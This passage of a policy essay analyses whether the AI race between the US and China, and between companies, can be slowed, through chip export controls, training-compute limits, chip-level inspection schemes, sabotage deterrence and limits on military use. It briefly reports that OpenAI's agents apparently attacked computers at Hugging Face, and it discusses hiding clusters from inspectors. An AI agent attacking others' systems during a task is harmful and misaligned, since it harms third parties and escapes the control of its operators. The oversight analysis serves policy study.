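These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Several things probably made them easier:

- The failures had already happened, and outsiders knew about them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.
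- Safety and profit pointed the same way. Few businesses want to buy an agent that attacks other people's computers.
- Both companies had similar trouble in the same summer, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by stopping alone.
- The summer pauses were short and covered only part of the work. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it had a new model to sell when it shelved the next one.

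Outside pressure may have contributed in September, when a US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, but that was too late to explain the August pauses. The companies themselves are the main source for what they stopped and for how long.

As in 1967, the developers stopped after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's policy concerns the harder task of stopping before a disaster, when nobody can be sure that the danger is real and a rival may not stop. Competition seems to have weakened commitments to stop in advance much more than it weakened the response to an accident. This is reassuring about failures that leave time to learn from them, but much less so about a loss of control that nobody could reverse.

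### Limits on testing and limits on use

The table grades the connection between each decision and the rivalry.

| Decision | Rivals | Effect | Evidence that rivalry caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet crew flies without spacesuits or ejection seats, 1964 | States | Less care | Documented cause |
| Kennedy orders nuclear tests to resume, 1961 | States | Less restraint | Documented cause |
| Atmospheric test ban, 1963 | States | More restraint | Contrary case |
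| Pentagon orders faster deployment of AI, January 2026 | States | Pressure on testing | Stated reason |
| Pentagon demands "any lawful use", 2025–26 | States | Fewer limits on use | Stated reason for the wider strategy, with other likely motives |
| Anthropic ties delay to a lead, February 2026 | Companies | Weaker promise to stop | Stated reason |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work, 2026 | Companies | More care | Contrary case |

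The evidence that racing loosens limits on testing is moderately strong. Voskhod 1 shows that a government will accept more danger to beat a rival, and in 2026 both the Pentagon and Anthropic cited competition as a reason for weakening a safeguard. But these are only a few cases, and people remember Voskhod 1, whose crew flew without spacesuits, better than the launches that engineers quietly postponed. In AI, the record so far consists mostly of changes to rules and promises. None of these documents identifies an accident caused by cutting a test short to beat a rival.

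The evidence that racing loosens limits on use is weaker. The Pentagon tried to remove such limits and punished a company that kept two of them. But the demand for unrestricted lawful use can be explained without a rival state, and the law still restricts what the military may do. Wider permission is also not the same as a worse use. To show that racing had led to a worse use, researchers would have to find a military use of AI that the old terms prohibited and show that fear of a rival was the reason for it.

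## Whether a race can be slowed

A government that fears a race can try to slow its rival, agree with the rival that both will slow down, or threaten to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. The United States has restricted Chinese supercomputing since 2015, so there is evidence about the first method. The other two are still mostly proposals. Governments can also rule out particular uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, without slowing its development.

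### Restricting China's supercomputers

In 2015 the US Commerce Department refused Intel a licence to sell new processors for a planned upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. The upgraded machine did not appear on the TOP500 until June 2018. It used a Chinese accelerator instead of Intel's and reached 61.4 petaflop/s on Linpack, 1.8 times the original speed. The refusal probably delayed the upgrade by two or three years.

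China kept first place after the refusal, because TaihuLight took the lead with Chinese processors in June 2016. Work on TaihuLight must have begun before the refusal, since designing a processor and building a machine around it takes longer than a year. The machine therefore does not prove that the refusal backfired, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A supercomputer in Jinan had already run on an earlier chip from the same Chinese family in 2011. The accelerator for Tianhe-2 was probably also under way before the refusal, since Lu Yutong, who later led the LineShine project, described it at a conference in July 2015.

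Washington then widened the restrictions. It put Sugon, a large Chinese supercomputer manufacturer, on the Entity List in 2019, and added Phytium and four national supercomputing centres in 2021. In October 2022 it extended the restrictions from named organisations to every supercomputer in China. Companies now needed a licence to supply parts for these machines, including many parts made abroad with American technology. In its official notice, the Commerce Department's export-control office justified this by the danger that such computers would help with weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022).

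The 2022 rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in double precision, or 200 in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet or less, according to BakerHostetler's *Expanded Export Controls on Doing Business with China*. That volume is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling. The size limit presumably stops officials from counting ordinary computers scattered across a large site as one supercomputer. About 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the single-precision threshold, so the rule covers AI clusters too.

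LineShine's peak is about 27 times the double-precision threshold. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists 92 compute cabinets for the machine, so any four of them would count as a supercomputer under the rule. It also relays reports that LineShine contains no foreign processors or accelerators. If so, the rule did not stop China from building the machine, though it may have kept American chips out of it.

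### Whether the controls backfired

Engineers began work on LineShine's hardware the year after the 2022 supercomputer rule, which fits the claim that American controls sped up Chinese chip-making. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) repeats a suggestion that American chip bans were a key reason for LineShine's unusual design without accelerators. But China already had New Sunway, which uses Chinese processors, by 2021, so the 2022 rule can't explain how China became able to build such machines. Earlier restrictions may have contributed.

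The claim also depends on what China would have built without the controls, which nobody can observe. If Chinese centres would have bought American accelerators and built a machine twice as fast as LineShine by 2024, then the controls slowed Chinese science, even though LineShine set a record. But those purchases might also have left Chinese chip designers short of customers, in which case the controls helped China's chip industry. The controls could have had both effects, because a country can get better at making chips while having fewer to use.

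Comparing technologies that the United States restricted at different times could help test the claim. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), for example, describes a December 2024 rule that revised the controls on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data quickly. If Chinese work on this memory sped up only after the rule, that would support the claim. But the comparison would be imperfect, since officials are likely to restrict what they think China cannot yet make, and Chinese companies may have started early because they expected the restriction.

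### Why AI chips are different

Controls may hamper Chinese AI even though they did not stop China from taking first place on Linpack. LineShine needed a one-time supply of about 45,000 processors, and its peak speed at 8-bit precision is only about a seventieth of Colossus 2's.

A government can accept expensive chips and a factory that discards many of those it makes to get one record-breaking computer, but a company that needs a million chips and has to earn the money back cannot do so for long. The United States and its allies have also kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, which makes it harder for Chinese factories to produce good chips in large numbers.

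American policy on selling finished AI chips has been less consistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips and received approval for about a quarter of them. If all the approved chips were as fast as the H200, they would have about 60 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. It is unclear how many arrived.

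Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that there was a "paucity of orders" for H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that someone expected high demand, so perhaps Chinese companies wanted to buy the chips more than their government wanted them to. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December.

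Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule issued on 16 November to restrict this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores

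1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

so the limit is about 758 H100s, which agrees with the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Colossus 2 is nearly 2,000 times larger.

Congress wants to go further. Eastland reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed in early December. One would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Another would require manufacturers to track where exported chips go, and the third would tighten controls on chip-making tools.

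Critics warn that by keeping Nvidia out of China, these measures could give the Chinese company Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, whose company would benefit from selling chips in China, made the same argument to Congress. How much it matters depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If it can't meet demand, Chinese AI companies will have less computing power for as long as the shortage lasts.

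Smuggling makes the controls less effective. Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (Khaleej Times, 2026) also reports that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October, although it was on an American blacklist.

Officials justify the controls by pointing to harmful uses, but they cannot see how chips are used once they reach China, so the controls mainly limit quantity and speed. The November rule makes a small attempt to distinguish between uses by exempting rented computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The exemption relies on a filing with the Commerce Department.

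### What a shared limit would have to count

If two countries agreed to slow down together, they would need something to measure. AI capability is a poor choice because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, present tests of it are imprecise and often wrong. Most proposals therefore limit the number of operations used to train a model. That number is

chips × speed of each chip × share of the speed actually used × time.

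An H100 has a peak of 989 teraflop/s at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Inspectors could check a reported total against the model's size and the amount of text used to train it, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for each token (a piece of text). A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 operations.

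The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24, so inspectors could safely ignore smaller clusters. The American limit on renting chips is looser. A company with 758 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 39 days, but would need more than ten years for 10^26.

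A fixed limit on computation becomes less effective as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued, after three years 10^26 operations would achieve what had taken about 2.3 × 10^27 at the start. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or restrict research on better methods, which is much harder to observe than a data centre. They would also have to decide whether to count the computing that a finished model uses to solve problems or to produce training material for its successor.

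### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then work out what they were being used for. Finding them is easier than it sounds, because very few factories can make advanced AI chips and large data centres need a lot of electricity. The tracking that Congress wants for export controls could also help enforce a treaty. An industry group that includes Nvidia used to call tracking untested and possibly unworkable, but in late November Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use software that reports where its chips are.

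China might not trust a tracker designed by an American company. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and "backdoor" features in another chip. A shared limit would need devices that both sides could examine.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what AI chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, compare their fingerprints with the record, and rerun short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched.

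They would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n would be

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 per cent of the chips were involved in a violation, inspecting a sample of 300 would catch it 95 per cent of the time. The sample size would be the same for a cluster of 100,000 chips as for one of a million. But the method works only for chips that inspectors know about, and developers would want assurance that inspectors could not steal the model.

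A secret cluster would escape such checks. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 14 megawatts, slightly less than the German supercomputer JUPITER, and a large factory could conceal that. The cluster would need nearly ten months to reach 10^26 operations, which gives spies and informants some time to find it, but it could exceed the stricter limit of 10^24 in three days.

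### Lessons from nuclear arms control

Hostile states have accepted intrusive checks before. New START, the American–Russian treaty that ran until February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Russia stopped taking part in 2023, after its invasion of Ukraine wrecked relations, so even a treaty with good inspections can fail for reasons other than cheating.

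An agreement to slow a race can fail if it limits the wrong thing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, but not the number of warheads. Both then put more warheads on each missile. Developers could respond similarly to a limit on training by putting more effort into algorithms or running finished models for longer.

The nuclear comparison is too hopeful in one respect. Each side had thousands of warheads, so hiding a few dozen would have brought little advantage, but a small secret AI project might bring a large one if AI can speed up its own development. Inspecting AI data centres would also disturb more people and expose more trade secrets than inspecting missile bases, because data centres serve millions of ordinary customers. However, Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements.

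### Proposals to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman made the same promise and that Musk, who owns another leading developer, wrote that "Dario is right".

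The first step, which the two companies promised to take, does not slow anyone down. Evaluators inside a company can tell outsiders whether it is being careful, which would make a later agreement easier to trust. The second step would affect speed, but competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law unless the government approves. A coordinated slowdown would also protect companies that are already ahead, including Anthropic, from newcomers.

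Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less enthusiastic about a joint slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he implied that it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own model. A company can delay a faulty product by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. But his example is weak evidence that a company would delay a system that seems to work well when a competitor is about to release a similar one.

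The Trump administration objects for different reasons. Trump told Fox News in November that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said that attackers were using Chinese AI models, and that the best defence was for American companies to stay at the frontier. Defenders would still need good AI during a shared slowdown, because attackers would keep the models they already have. But defenders could stay up to date without developing every new capability as fast as possible, and attackers would also have to wait longer for better models.

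Other politicians think pacing is too weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If the United States adopted a ban and China did not, the United States would be slowing alone, and the effect would depend on how China responded.

### Threatening sabotage

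*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage, rather than a treaty, to deter states from rushing to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who had bought the newspaper advertisement about "the AI War" two months earlier. They named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No state would try to gain dominance through AI, because each would know that its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

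The sabotage could escalate gradually. A rival would start by spying, then might secretly corrupt a training run, hack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already more or less in this position, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. To make the situation safer, they suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and let others inspect them.

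Sabotage has delayed a weapons programme without causing a war. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. But Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Sabotage might similarly delay an AI programme, though a nuclear power could retaliate in ways that Iran could not.

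Critics doubt that the threat would be stable. Under mutual assured destruction, a government can deter an attack without acting first, because its surviving missiles could still retaliate. Under the AI version, it has to act before the rival succeeds, based on a guess about how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a state may miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for a rush to superintelligence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) also questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

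The decision to attack a rival's project depends heavily on a guess about whether the project will succeed. Suppose a government rates the loss it would suffer from a rival's dominance at 100 and the harm it would suffer from attacking, including the risk of war, at 20. If sabotage were certain to work, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the government put the chance of a successful dash above 20 per cent. If sabotage worked only half the time, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent. A government that put the chance at 50 per cent would attack in both cases, and half the time the project it attacked would have failed anyway.

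The threat also gives developers a reason to hide their clusters, spread them out or put them underground, which would make both sabotage and treaty inspections harder. The case for the threat is strongest when a decisive lead is possible and progress is easy to see, but rapid self-improvement might make progress hard to see just when such a lead becomes possible. Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of attack is a reason not to race at all.

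### Talks and the White House accord

The United States and China have started to talk about AI while tightening restrictions on each other. In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

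In November Bessent said the dialogue was under way. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi again (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

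The incident channel needs much more work before it can carry useful warnings. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on how serious an incident must be to qualify. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could count. Warnings would also need to be fast, and after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI took more than a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If a similar attack hit a Chinese hospital, a prompt American explanation might keep Beijing from treating it as an act of war.

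Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits how fast anyone develops AI or what they use it for. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States and China may not be able to agree on much more for now, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

In the United States, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor might discover that a company had skipped a test, but the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI or ban any use of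 it.

### Limiting uses instead of speed

The clearest agreement between the United States and China is about how AI is used. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after the meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had gone further, agreeing that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that no "major military operation" should start without a human being.

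The 2026 understanding covers more but is less definite. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi says the two countries should keep AI under human control. This is vaguer than Bessent's version. Nobody has published a definition of a major operation. Maven can allow an officer to approve a target every 45 seconds. An officer working at that pace is involved in each decision, but perhaps not in a way that would prevent many mistakes.

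The table shows what each measure would limit if it worked.

| Measure | Speed | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Yes, China's | Only indirectly |
| Shared limit on training | Yes, both countries' | No |
| Threat of sabotage | Yes, for a dash toward dominance | No |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | No |
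| 2024 statement on nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| 2026 understanding on military decisions | No | Yes |

Limits on how AI is used are easier to accept. A country that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons can still train models as fast as it likes, sell them abroad and use them in factories. It also has its own reasons to keep that promise, since no leader wants to lose a city because of a software error. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and he could defend it while insisting that the United States must stay ahead.

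Promises to keep AI out of nuclear command are harder to verify than limits on computing hardware. Inspectors can count chips or measure a data centre's electricity use, but no nuclear power will let a rival read the software in its command system. Even if one did, engineers could change the software the next day. Such a promise is therefore most reliable where breaking it brings little advantage. A country that feared it would have only a few minutes to respond to an attack might decide that automation was worth the risk, as the Soviet Union did when it developed its "dead hand" system.

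Such promises are harder to keep in ordinary combat than in decisions about nuclear launch. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may rely on a machine's advice unless the limits are clear. The Pentagon is moving in the same direction. Frudd reports that on 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

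The two kinds of limit also protect against different dangers. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch would not stop a laboratory from losing control of a new model or help a university that cannot afford memory chips. A limit on training would slow the arrival of more dangerous models, but an army could keep using the models it already has.
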